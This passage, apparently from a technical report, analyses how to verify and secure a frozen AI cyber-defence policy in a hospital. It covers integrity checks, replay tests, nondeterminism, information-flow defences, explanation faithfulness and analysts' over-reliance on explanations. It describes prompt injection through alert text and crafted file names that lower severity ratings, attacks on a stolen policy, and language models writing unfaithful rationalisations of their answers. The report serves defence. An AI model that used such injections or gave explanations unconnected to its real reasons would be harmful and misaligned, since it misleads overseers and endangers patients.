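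This is better version control than many products have, but anyone who can change the variable can change the policy without altering a weight file, so every hash would still match. Vallabhaneni and colleagues do not say who has that access.

A signature check wouldn't necessarily show that the approved policy is the one running. Suppose the hospital's server holds 14 policies, all signed by the vendor: the approved one, an approved fallback, nine retired versions and three candidates still in testing. All 14 would pass the check. An intruder could switch to a retired version with a known weakness, or a hurried engineer could start a candidate that later fails its tests.

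The vendor should keep only the approved policy and the fallback on the server. The service should check the policy's hash against a signed list of approved versions, rather than accept any policy the vendor has ever signed. Requiring two people to approve every switch would protect better against misuse, but it would be slow at night, when a faulty policy may be isolating machines that nurses need. A reasonable compromise is to let one person on duty switch to the fallback and require two people for any other change. Every switch should trigger an alert to someone who did not make it.

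If the service copies the version name into its log from the environment variable, the log will show "version 12" even after someone has replaced the contents of version 12's folder. Logging a hash calculated from the loaded weights avoids this.

### What each check can show

The hospital can check the freeze in four ways, which detect different problems:

| Check | What a pass shows | What may still be wrong |
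|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file matches the reference copy | The service may have loaded another file |
| Signature | The named signer approved these files | The signer may have approved them for testing, or have since retired them |
| Hardware attestation | This machine loaded the listed software | Someone may have changed the copy in memory since |
| Replay | The system gives the expected outputs on the test inputs | It may behave differently on other inputs |

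Hardware attestation relies on a security chip in the server. As the machine starts, each piece of software records a hash of the next piece before running it, and the chip stores these hashes. The chip then signs the record with a key that never leaves the chip. The signed record includes a new random number from the person checking, which prevents anyone from presenting an old record as current. By default the record usually covers only the software that starts the machine, so the vendor has to add the policy service and its weights. Attestation is most useful when the hospital doesn't fully trust the people who administer the server, because they can edit a log more easily than they can forge the chip's signature.

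None of the first three checks links a particular decision to a particular policy. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual proposal, not a standard, Sharif notes that Sigstore signs stored model files but not the models' outputs. Sharif proposes signed statements that tie each output to a model version, and claims that no production system provides them. A hospital could get part of the benefit by having the policy service sign every log entry, although an intruder who controlled the service could sign false entries.

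### A replay test on 1,000 observations

In a replay test, the hospital sends stored inputs to the running system and compares the outputs with earlier ones. In this invented example, the vendor stores 1,000 observations from the simulated network, each with the policy's recurrent state and the 1,801 scores that the approved policy produced on a reference machine. The hospital sends the observations to the live service, which returns its scores without acting on them or changing its current state.

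Requiring every digit to match would cause false alarms whenever the two machines had different processors. To choose a tolerance, the vendor runs the approved policy on three types of machine. None of the 1,801,000 scores differs between machines by more than 0.00002, so the vendor allows differences of up to 0.0001, five times that amount.

The vendor then works out which actions could change within that tolerance. If every score can move by up to 0.0001, the gap between two scores can shrink by up to 0.0002. When the best action's score is ahead of the next by more than that, differences within the tolerance can't change which action is chosen. The gap is large enough in 996 of the observations, and the other four are near ties.

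The policy passes if every score is within the tolerance and all 996 clear choices stay the same. Choices that were near ties may change. The vendor also runs the test on two deliberately altered versions of the policy to confirm that it can detect a change.

| Version running | Observations with a score outside the tolerance | Changed actions among the 996 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved policy | 0 | 0 |
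| Same weights, updated input averages | 958 | 31 |
| One extra night of training | 1,000 | 7 |

Comparing scores is a much more sensitive test than comparing actions. The extra training changed the scores on every observation, but it changed only seven of the clear choices. A test that compared only the actions on 50 randomly chosen observations would have about a 70% chance of missing all seven.

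The second row shows that replay can catch a change outside the weights, which a hash of the weight file would miss. But this works only if the stored observations are raw measurements. If the vendor had stored already normalised inputs, the test would have skipped the step that changed.

A replay test can still miss rare problems. If someone altered the system to misbehave on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 would have less than a 10% chance of including such an input. An intruder could also program the service to recognise the test observations and return the stored scores. To make this harder, the hospital can choose 1,000 decisions at random from last week's log and have the vendor replay them on the reference machine. The intruder cannot predict which decisions will be checked. The log would need to include all 1,801 scores for each decision, about 62 MB a day at one decision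 every ten seconds.

### Why identical requests to a language model can give different outputs

Replay is harder for the encoder, because a language model may give different outputs for identical requests. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that this can happen even with a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model always picks the most likely token (a word or piece of a word).

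The underlying cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits but also round, so the order of addition can still affect the result.

The order of additions can change because servers handle several requests together in a batch. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the programs that run on graphics processors divide their additions differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends on who else is using the server. The resulting differences are tiny but spread through the network's layers and can eventually change a token. If the encoder gives "medium" severity a probability of 0.4301 and "high" 0.4299, a small rounding difference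 could make "high" more probable, and the policy would receive "high" instead of "medium".

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an explanation for this variation from He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, who argue that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the same request lands in a different batch each time. The paper calls a common explanation, that many calculations finish in an unpredictable order, incomplete. *DiFR* (2025) points out another source of variation in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. The choice of parts can depend on other requests in the batch.

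The hospital can act on this explanation because its encoder runs on its own machines. The vendor can process one alert at a time, so that the batch never varies, and turn off features that reuse earlier calculations. If the hospital gets 30 alerts a minute and each takes half a second, the encoder is busy for 15 seconds of every minute. A busier site could use batch-invariant software, which gives the same result whatever else is in the batch. *DiFR* explains that with such software and fixed hardware, a verifier can rerun the model once and check for an exact match. *LLM-42* proposes making outputs repeatable by producing tokens provisionally and then verifying them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites earlier work in which more precise arithmetic made results more stable.

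An encoder that fills in three fields gains nothing from giving two different answers to the same alert. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference in general because variation is, in its view, central to how language models work. That may be a fair concern for a model that writes essays or explores ideas, but not for this encoder.

### Checking a language model that cannot repeat itself exactly

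A vendor that relies on a hosted model has less control over what is running. *Stochastic CHAOS* reports that OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may get slightly different responses over time, and provides a system_fingerprint field to help them track changes. Even an open model's name doesn't fully identify what is running. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* mentions that identical open weights have performed differently at different providers. The differences are consistent with changes in prompt templates, serving software or quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory.

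*DiFR* adds that exact comparison is often impossible because real deployments mix types of processor and software. The verifier then has to distinguish harmless numerical noise from a changed model. This is feasible because the noise seems to be rare. When *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* tested OpenAI's service with fixed seeds over thousands of completions, the divergences were sparse and concentrated at a few token positions.

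Comparing whole texts exaggerates the noise, because one different token can change everything after it. *Beyond Reproducibility* instead measures variation in the probabilities of individual tokens. A vendor can do something similar by feeding each alert and its recorded output to a reference copy of the encoder, one token at a time, and checking at each step whether the copy also ranks the next recorded token first.

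In an invented example, 1,000 alerts with 30 output tokens each give 30,000 positions to compare. The unchanged encoder disagrees with the reference copy at 12 positions (0.04%), and a quantised version disagrees at 540 (1.8%). A limit of 60 disagreements would pass the first and flag the second. But a small, targeted change that affected only alerts containing a certain phrase would probably stay under the limit. The hospital should therefore check where the disagreements occur as well as how many there are, because five that all lower the severity of alerts from the same server are more worrying than twelve scattered over unimportant words.

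If the check tolerates small differences in output, an intruder who controlled the server could also hide stolen data in the choice between nearly equal tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* raises a smaller risk, that outsiders might use variation in the outputs to learn about a provider's hardware, batch size or workload. Both risks are further reasons to make the encoder exactly repeatable where that is practical for the hospital.

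### What European aviation regulators ask of a frozen model

Aviation regulators have said more than most regulators about what they expect of a model that doesn't learn in operation. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covers only models that learn offline and are "frozen" at approval. It also excludes reinforcement learning, so the hospital's policy would be outside its scope even if it were perfectly frozen.

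Even for a frozen model, this guidance requires the applicant to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the model performs well on new data and in all foreseeable conditions. The system must also record data for continuous safety monitoring and to help investigate accidents. At first, EASA would not accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, in components at the two most critical assurance levels for aircraft. It would accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at a low assurance level. This caution seems justified because a fixed model can still be wrong in ways that nobody has found.

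EASA is still developing its rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026. On 3 June 2026, the agency released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. According to EASA (2026), this issue adds reinforcement learning and systems that work with a remote human user or none at all. Its consultation closed on 12 August. The announcement does not mention learning in operation, so it gives no sign that EASA is ready to accept such learning.

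In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) includes configuration control and performance monitoring in AI assurance. It suggests asking applicants how they will detect cyber threats, unexpected behaviour and changes in the data after deployment. It also says that a tool may need its own qualification if people rely on its output in a safety-related activity without a full independent check. By that standard, a hospital that accepted a policy solely because the vendor's replay software reported a pass would need evidence that the software works.

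## Limiting a language model to encoding inputs and explaining decisions

The hospital's frozen policy receives a language model's encoding of each alert instead of the original text, so a change in the encoding can change the decision even though every file still passes its checks. Restricting the model to encoding and explaining may limit it a lot or a little, depending on where its outputs go.

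Three equations describe one step of the system:

$$z = \text{encoder}(x), \qquad a = \text{policy}(z), \qquad e = \text{explainer}(x, z, a)$$

Here x is everything that arrives at that step, z is what the policy reads, a is the action and e is the explanation. Ordinary software copies the network measurements from x into z unchanged, so the language model writes only the part of z that comes from alert text.

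### What each role can change

Substituting the first equation into the second gives a = policy(encoder(x)). The explanation e does not appear in this expression, so the vendor could delete the explainer, or replace it with one that writes nonsense, and the policy would choose the same action. This holds however capable the explainer is, as long as neither the encoder nor the policy takes e as input.

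The encoder can influence the policy's actions. If the policy isolates a machine for one value of z and waits for another, an encoder that can produce both values can determine which action the policy takes. It has no influence only if the policy ignores its output, in which case it serves no purpose. The statement that "the language model does not choose actions" is therefore accurate for the explainer but misleading for the encoder.

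The result for the explainer covers only the policy's own choice. Where a person must approve the action, as in SENTINEL-RL, the final action is b = analyst(a, e), so the explanation e can change it. The hospital's policy acts immediately, so its explainer can't affect the current action. But if an analyst reads e and later reconnects a machine, that changes the network and therefore the next x.

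### How much the encoder can pass on

One way to compare encoders is to count their possible outputs. Suppose the hospital's encoder names one of 600 machines, one of 12 types of event and one of four levels of severity. That makes 28,800 combinations, or about 14.8 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. The vendor can reduce this by taking the machine's identifier from the alert's header, which the monitoring software writes. The model can then output only 48 combinations (5.6 bits), and a sentence hidden in an alert can no longer make the policy isolate a different machine.

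Many encoders instead produce a free vector, a list of numbers with no fixed meanings. A vector of 256 numbers at 32 bits each can carry 8,192 bits. Free vectors are useful because they can represent things nobody made a field for. For example, fixed fields might record an attack through a printer driver as "other", while a vector could place it close to similar attacks that the policy has seen.

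The third option is to have no language model at run time. In the system that Martinez and colleagues built, the model gave advice only during training. After a warm-up period, their program periodically showed the model up to 20 recent situations in which an intrusion had begun to spread. For each machine, the model recommended a remedy from a short list, such as restoring it from a clean copy, and the code rejected anything else. The policy always chose its own action and earned a small capped bonus if this matched the advice, which could add at most 1 point to the score over a 100-step episode.

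The final policies beat the same learning method without advice in all four settings, by 1.8 to 18 points. In the setting with the largest gain, the final policy scored −9.7, compared with −27.7 without advice. These results come from simulated networks of 13 machines, so they don't show how well the method would work in a hospital.

The adviser's influence remains after it is discarded, because the policy's weights keep whatever habits the bonus encouraged. For example, if an intrusion reached a machine that the latest advice hadn't mentioned, the code gave the full bonus for restoring that machine, which could teach the policy to restore machines too readily. But the vendor can test for such habits before release, and the deployed system has no language model for an intruder to reach.

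| Design | Possible outputs per alert | Can alert text sway a decision through the model? | Can the vendor try every output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields, including the machine | 28,800 | Yes, including which machine | Yes, with some effort |
| Fixed fields, machine taken from the header | 48 | Yes | Yes, easily |
| Free vector | Up to 2^8,192 | Yes | No |
| No language model at run time | None | No | Nothing to try |

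The last design suits a simulator that reports events in a structured form. Suppose 90% of the hospital's alerts carry machine-readable codes or follow patterns that simple rules can sort. At a total of 30 alerts a minute, the other 10% comes to 4,320 a day, far too many for analysts to read. This volume gives the hospital a reason to want an encoder, but fixed fields are the safer choice unless tests show that the policy performs much worse with them.

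Counting bits says little about harm, however. One bit is enough to decide whether an infected server stays connected.

### Rules for untrusted text

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and limits what it can affect. One of its rules is that untrustworthy data should not influence actions that require trustworthy inputs (*SPA*, 2026). *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies a strict version of this rule to language models, requiring that once a model has read untrusted text, the text cannot trigger a harmful action.

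The hospital can't fully comply, because the policy exists to respond to alerts and an intruder can write part of an alert. But it can limit what one piece of text affects. In one of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, a separate copy of the model processes each document and returns only a constrained answer, such as whether a file is an invoice. A malicious file may cause its own misclassification, but it can't affect how the model classifies the others. Resetting the hospital's encoder after every alert has the same effect, since a sentence in one alert then can't lower the severity assigned to the next.

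CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, protects assistants that use tools. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, it works as follows:

1. A privileged language model reads the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. Ordinary software runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an email address, a quarantined language model extracts it. This model has no tools.
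4. The software stores the extracted value with tags recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each use of a tool, a rule examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or blocks the call.

An injected instruction can reach the quarantined model but not the plan. It can still change the value that model extracts, so CaMeL needs the tags and rules. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that separating the two models does not by itself protect the values that determine which branch of a plan to follow. Every decision in the hospital is a branch of this kind. The tags also have to stay attached at each step, and *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that one implementation of CaMeL lost them during extraction.

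Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any of it runs. Under one rule from their security operations examples, if a machine's name came from the quarantined model, a separate step must confirm it before the system can isolate that machine.

The hospital vendor could adapt this rule for the 40 machines that patients depend on most. The software runs the policy twice, once with the encoder's real output and once with its fields set to "unknown", a value that the vendor included in training. It isolates the machine only if both runs choose isolation. If only one does, an analyst decides. This catches an injection that would cut off a healthy machine or keep an infected one connected, as long as the second run can choose correctly from the network measurements alone.

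### What typed outputs can guarantee

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested fixed fields. Their quarantined model can pass only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from an approved list to the model that acts. In a shopping assistant, for example, it gives each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The acting model receives only the median of each score, so a single malicious review has little effect.

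| Assistant | Tasks completed, ordinary design | Tasks completed, typed design | Attack success, ordinary design | Attack success, typed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The typed design performed much worse in bug fixing, where the wording of a report often matters, but no worse on tasks where a few numbers could carry the necessary information. A hospital alert is probably more like a meeting time than a bug report, but the vendor would need to measure this.

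The zeros mean that no injected command reached the acting model. This is less reassuring for the hospital, because its policy is not a language model and can't follow a written command anyway. The danger for the hospital is a false value, such as "low" for a serious intrusion, and Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system whose tags include each value's type. FIDES ranks a yes-or-no value below a choice from a list, and a choice from a list below free text, because each can carry less information than the next. A rule can then allow a yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted email but reject a sentence from the same email.

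On a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, an ordinary agent allowed 152 successful injections, after Costa and colleagues removed the cases that the benchmark had misjudged. FIDES allowed 21 with its rules off and none with them on. The researchers had marked every field that the attacks used as untrusted, so this result shows that the rules work when the labels are right. A hospital would have to work out its own labels without knowing the attacks. With GPT-4o, FIDES also completed only 52.5% of banking tasks with its rules on, compared with 98.8% for the unprotected agent. The researchers did not include typed outputs in the system they tested, so Jacob and colleagues provide better evidence on types.

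FIDES's formal secrecy guarantee covers data that the agent copies, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) considers the guarantee weakest where data and control are interchangeable. The hospital has a similar gap in integrity, because its encoder affects the policy's choices without copying any text into an action.

The explainer also needs rules, because it reads x, which may contain injected text, and writes free text for an analyst. The vendor could give it only z and a, but then it couldn't mention details such as a file name. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a compromise in which the model writes a placeholder and ordinary software fills in the real value afterwards. The analyst would then see the suspicious file name quoted from the alert, but the explainer would never have read it.

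### A reworded alert that changes the action

A small calculation shows how sensitive a decision can be to wording. Suppose a simplified policy reads a vector of two numbers. It multiplies them by the weights 0.8 and −0.6, adds the results, and isolates the machine if the score is at least 0.40. An alert reads "Repeated failed logins, then a large file transfer", and the encoder turns it into (0.70, 0.20). Someone rewords it as "Large file transfer after several failed logins", and the encoder produces (0.66, 0.28). The scores are:

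$$0.8 \times 0.70 - 0.6 \times 0.20 = 0.44$$

$$0.8 \times 0.66 - 0.6 \times 0.28 = 0.36$$

The policy isolates the machine in the first case and waits in the second, although the two alerts describe the same events.

Engineers often compare vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Here it is

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.66 + 0.20 \times 0.28}{0.728 \times 0.717} \approx 0.99$$

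where the numbers in the denominator are the lengths of the vectors. A vendor who accepted any rewording with a similarity above 0.95 would pass this one.

Cosine similarity misses the problem because it treats every direction alike, while the policy's score depends on one direction much more than others. The first number fell by 0.04 and the second rose by 0.08. Both changes lower the score, by a total of 0.08, twice the original margin of 0.04. A larger move to (0.76, 0.28) would have left the score unchanged at 0.44. Cosine similarity also ignores length. The vector (0.35, 0.10) has a similarity of exactly 1 with the original but scores only 0.22.

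For this policy, the smallest change that can bring a score s down to the threshold τ has length

$$d = \frac{s - \tau}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, which is 1 in this example. A change of length 0.04 is enough. The formula applies only to a policy that adds up weighted inputs. In a network with several layers, small changes may grow or shrink along the way, so the vendor has to measure how often rewording changes the action.

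A slight shift inside the language model usually leaves a fixed field unchanged, so "high" stays "high". If the shift crosses a boundary, the policy's input jumps from "high" to "medium". The policy's decision should flip less often than with free vectors, but it can still flip.

### Injected text and silent model updates

If the vendor uses an openly available encoder, an intruder can download a copy, try thousands of file names on it, and use the one that lowers the severity most. An odd but harmless-looking name may work better than an instruction such as "mark this alert as low severity", which a filter or an analyst might notice.

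A hosted encoder can also change without an attack if its supplier updates the model under the same name, and the policy's hash would still match.

With free vectors, updating the encoder can make the policy's input meaningless. Suppose the new encoder outputs the same two numbers in reverse order. The original alert becomes (0.20, 0.70) and scores −0.26, far below the threshold. Retraining an encoder doesn't necessarily preserve the meaning of each number, so the vendor should assume that a policy trained on one encoder's vectors will not work with another's.

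The effect is easier to miss with fixed fields. The old model might rate 120 of 1,000 alerts as high severity and the new one 85. Every output would still be valid, but the policy would isolate fewer machines.

The hospital's local copy of the encoder avoids this problem. A vendor that depends on a hosted model can send it the same 200 stored alerts every day and compare the fields with the approved ones. If an update changes the output for 2% of alerts, this check has about a 98% chance of finding at least one difference. When it finds one, the system should set the encoder's fields to "unknown" until someone has tested the new model.

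### Testing the encoder

A paraphrase test measures how often harmless rewording changes the action. In an invented example, the vendor takes 500 alerts and has people write four new versions of each, and analysts confirm that the meaning is unchanged. The vendor holds the network measurements and the policy's internal state fixed, runs every version, and counts the alerts for which at least one version changes the action. It also runs each original five times to check that random variation in the encoder isn't causing the changes.

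The vendor then repeats the test as an intruder would, by searching through 1,000 possible file names for each alert.

| Alerts for which the action changed | Fixed fields | Free vector |
|---|---|---|
| Original repeated five times | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Four harmless rewordings | 11 of 500 (2.2%) | 43 of 500 (8.6%) |
| Search through 1,000 file names | 60 of 500 (12%) | 215 of 500 (43%) |

The last row matters most for security, since an intruder will choose the wording that works. The 12% is only a lower limit on what an intruder could achieve with fixed fields, because a longer search might find more.

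The vendor can measure how much the decisions depend on the language model by rerunning recorded decisions with a different encoder, such as the supplier's next version, or with every field set to "unknown". If 140 of 1,000 actions change under "unknown", the encoder's output changed the action in 14% of decisions. A much lower figure would suggest that the hospital could manage without the encoder.

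Fixed fields also allow a more complete test. For each of 1,000 recorded decisions, the vendor can hold the measurements fixed and try all 48 combinations of event type and severity, which takes 48,000 quick runs of the policy. If the action stays the same under every combination in 830 of the decisions, the vendor can tell customers that in 83% of tested decisions, nothing the encoder could have written would have changed the action at that step, which is much more informative than a promise that the model "only encodes".

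The remaining 170 decisions are worth reviewing individually, particularly any in which some combination would stop the policy from isolating an infected machine. The test does not cover the effect a false field can have on later decisions through the policy's recurrent state, which is an important gap. The vendor can check for this effect by altering one alert at the start of a 500-step run and comparing all the actions that follow with those from an unaltered run.

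### Searching for paths back from the explainer

To test the claim that nothing flows back from e, the vendor replays one day of recorded inputs three times, with the explainer running normally, switched off, and writing random text. The day contains 8,640 decisions, one every ten seconds. If the random draws are the same in each run, all 8,640 actions should be identical across the three runs.

The vendor should compare times as well as actions. If the encoder and explainer share a processor, a long explanation can delay the next alert, and an intruder could cause this by triggering events that need long explanations. Running the two on separate processors or giving the encoder priority prevents the delay.

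Replay can't be used to find slower paths, because the recorded inputs stay the same whatever the explainer writes. To find them, the vendor can have the explainer add an unusual marker phrase to every explanation on a test copy of the system. Analysts use the copy normally for two weeks, and the vendor then searches for the phrase in everything that the encoder, the policy and the training programs read.

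| Path | How an explanation gets back | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | One language model does both jobs and keeps its conversation history | Run separate copies with no shared history |
| Tickets | An analyst pastes the explanation into a ticket, and a notification about the ticket reaches the encoder | Exclude ticket text from the encoder's input |
| Retraining data | An analyst's correction, made after reading the explanation, becomes a training example for the next policy | Collect some corrections from analysts who have not seen the explanation |

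Searching for a phrase can find the first two paths, but not how an explanation affects someone's judgement. SENTINEL-RL is exposed to this effect because the analysts who read a language model's explanations also give the feedback that refines the system's policies. The hospital vendor can measure the effect by hiding the explanation for a random 10% of decisions. If analysts reverse 60 of 1,000 decisions without explanations (6%) and 270 of 9,000 with them (3%), the explanations are changing the data that the next policy will learn from, even if each policy stays frozen.

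### Whether stated reasons match the real causes

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the decision. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a language model can choose an answer because of a superficial cue in the prompt and then write reasoning that rationalises it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes this result and one by Lanham and colleagues, who cut models' reasoning short or inserted errors into it. The models could still reach the right answer, which suggests that the written reasoning did not always produce it.

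*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without added hints, so the problem isn't just a product of experiments that plant cues or tamper with the text. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and changes its argument to support it each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), later work found that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure, so a good result on a public benchmark doesn't show that a model will explain hospital alerts faithfully.

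In all of these experiments, a model explained its own answer. The hospital's explainer has a harder task because it explains another system's decision. It receives x, z and a but has no access to the policy's internal calculation, so it can only suggest a plausible reason, which may be wrong.

The vendor can improve on this by first calculating how much each input contributed to the decision. In the two-number example, the first number contributed 0.8 × 0.70 = +0.56 to the score and the second contributed −0.6 × 0.20 = −0.12. For a real network, software can estimate each input's contribution by changing that input and rerunning the policy. The language model then only has to turn the results into a readable sentence.

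The vendor can also test the explanations by rerunning the policy. If the stated cause of an isolation is 35 logins a minute, the vendor sets the logins to a normal 20 and checks whether the policy still isolates the machine. Suppose the vendor does this for 200 explanations. Removing the stated cause changes the action in 130 cases (65%), while removing a different input at random changes it in 16 (8%). The explanations are clearly better than guesses, but in 70 cases the decision didn't depend on the stated cause. When the vendor supplies the calculated contributions, the figure rises from 130 to 182 (91%).

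Some of the remaining 18 explanations may still be accurate. If a machine shows two serious signs of intrusion and either alone would trigger the action, removing one doesn't change the action. So the vendor should also remove likely causes in pairs before concluding that an explanation is false.

### Whether explanations make people accept wrong advice

Even an accurate explanation can do harm if it persuades an analyst to accept a bad decision. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants were high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but generally couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. They were divided into five groups of 25, which saw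 different kinds of explanation.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 64.6% | 52.2% |
| Full reasoning | 76.0% | 55.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The last column follows from the accuracy figures that Palod and colleagues report. One-sided arguments made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, while arguments on both sides helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 5-point difference between the first and fourth rows could easily be due to chance, and even the 11.5-point difference between the last two rows isn't conclusive.

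Palod and colleagues also conclude that explanations increase "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But the group without explanations had the highest rate, 47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% for the other groups. They attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge. A more cautious reading is that explanations mostly increased acceptance in general and the study is too small to support much more than that.

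*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The net effect was positive, but according to the paper, this does not show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

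*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the best result for explanations, using questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants who saw only the AI's prediction agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With explanations from a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, though participants still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. Because the AI was right 60% of the time, these rates imply that about 73% of final answers were correct with explanations and 49% without.

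The difference between the studies may come from whether people could check what they read. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare the explanation with the passage. Most of Palod and colleagues' participants could not verify a long physics derivation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the wider research on explanations and reliance as conflicting, so this remains a plausible guess.

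None of these experiments involved security analysts, who have more expertise than the participants but work under time pressure and see hundreds of alerts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. The hospital should treat the published figures as a reason to run its own trial.

### One hundred errors in a thousand decisions

Suppose the vendor prepares 1,000 past decisions, 100 of which were wrong. One group of analysts reviews them without explanations and catches 60 of the errors. A comparable group reviews them with explanations and catches 40. The number of missed errors rises from 40 to 60, a 50% increase. If each error is an independent test, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about 6 to 34 points, so the explanations probably do harm, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

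The vendor also has to count how many of the 900 correct decisions each group wrongly reverses. Suppose the first group reverses 90 and the second only 36, because the explanations help its analysts understand unusual but correct actions.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that analysts missed | 40 | 60 |
| Correct decisions that analysts reversed | 90 | 36 |
| Wrong final decisions | 130 | 96 |

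Explanations now look better overall, with 34 fewer wrong outcomes, because they prevent 54 wrong reversals and add 20 missed errors. They are worthwhile if a missed error is less than 2.7 times as harmful as a wrong reversal (54 ÷ 20). That may well be true for an ordinary workstation. For the patient-records server, a missed intrusion could be a hundred times as harmful as a needless reversal, and the explanations would do more harm than good.

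If explanations also cut the average review from 4 minutes to 2.5, analysts save 25 hours over the 1,000 decisions. They could spend some of that time checking the most dangerous cases more carefully, which might prevent some of the 20 errors. But the hospital would have to plan for this, because a manager might just as easily use the saving to reduce staff.

### When explanations are worth having

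The strongest reason to keep the explainer is that analysts have little time to collect the evidence they need from many places. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working security operations centre. Its designers found that analysts repeatedly gathered information from several systems, while existing tools handled only single lookups. The assistant gathered the evidence and drafted reports, and the analysts made the final decisions. Analysts chose whether to use it, and the researchers told them to treat its output as decision support, not as authoritative.

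Explanations can also expose a faulty encoder. If the explanation shows the original alert next to the encoder's fields, an analyst may notice that the alert describes stolen passwords but a field contains "low". The explainer's summary alone would hide the mistake, especially if the same language model misread the alert both times. The vendor should have ordinary software display the alert and the fields so this check doesn't depend on the explainer.

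Showing analysts the evidence on both sides may also help. *ContextBuddy* (2025), a design for investigating intrusion alerts, shows evidence for and against each possible type of event and makes no recommendation. The hospital's analysts already know what the policy decided, because it has acted, but their screen can still list the evidence against an isolation as prominently as the evidence for it.

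The hospital could also have analysts record their own judgement before they see the explanation. The ContextBuddy paper notes that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but may lead experienced analysts to ignore good advice. Delay also slows review. The hospital could reserve it for decisions about critical servers, where missed errors do the most harm, and show explanations immediately for workstations, where quick review matters more.

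## Attacks on a frozen policy, drift, and when to update

Freezing a policy keeps its test results relevant, but it gives an outside attacker a fixed target. An intruder who fails today can try again tomorrow against the same policy and reuse whatever eventually works. The hospital's network and the methods of real attackers also keep changing, so the vendor has to decide when to update the policy.

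### How practice pays off

Suppose one attempt in 10,000 gets past the hospital's policy, and attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

A defender that wins 99.99% of the time has about an 86% chance of losing at least once to an attacker who makes 20,000 attempts. The attack that succeeds may then work again, at this hospital and at any other that runs the same policy.

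The time this takes depends on where the intruder practises. With a stolen copy of the policy and a rough simulator, an intruder might run 20 attempts a second and finish all 20,000 in 17 minutes. On the hospital's live network, at ten attempts a day, they would take about five and a half years. Failed attempts there also leave traces. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of starting an investigation that ends the intrusion, the intruder has only about a 2% chance of succeeding first (0.0001 ÷ 0.0051). Preventing theft of the policy file may therefore matter more than replacing the policy often.

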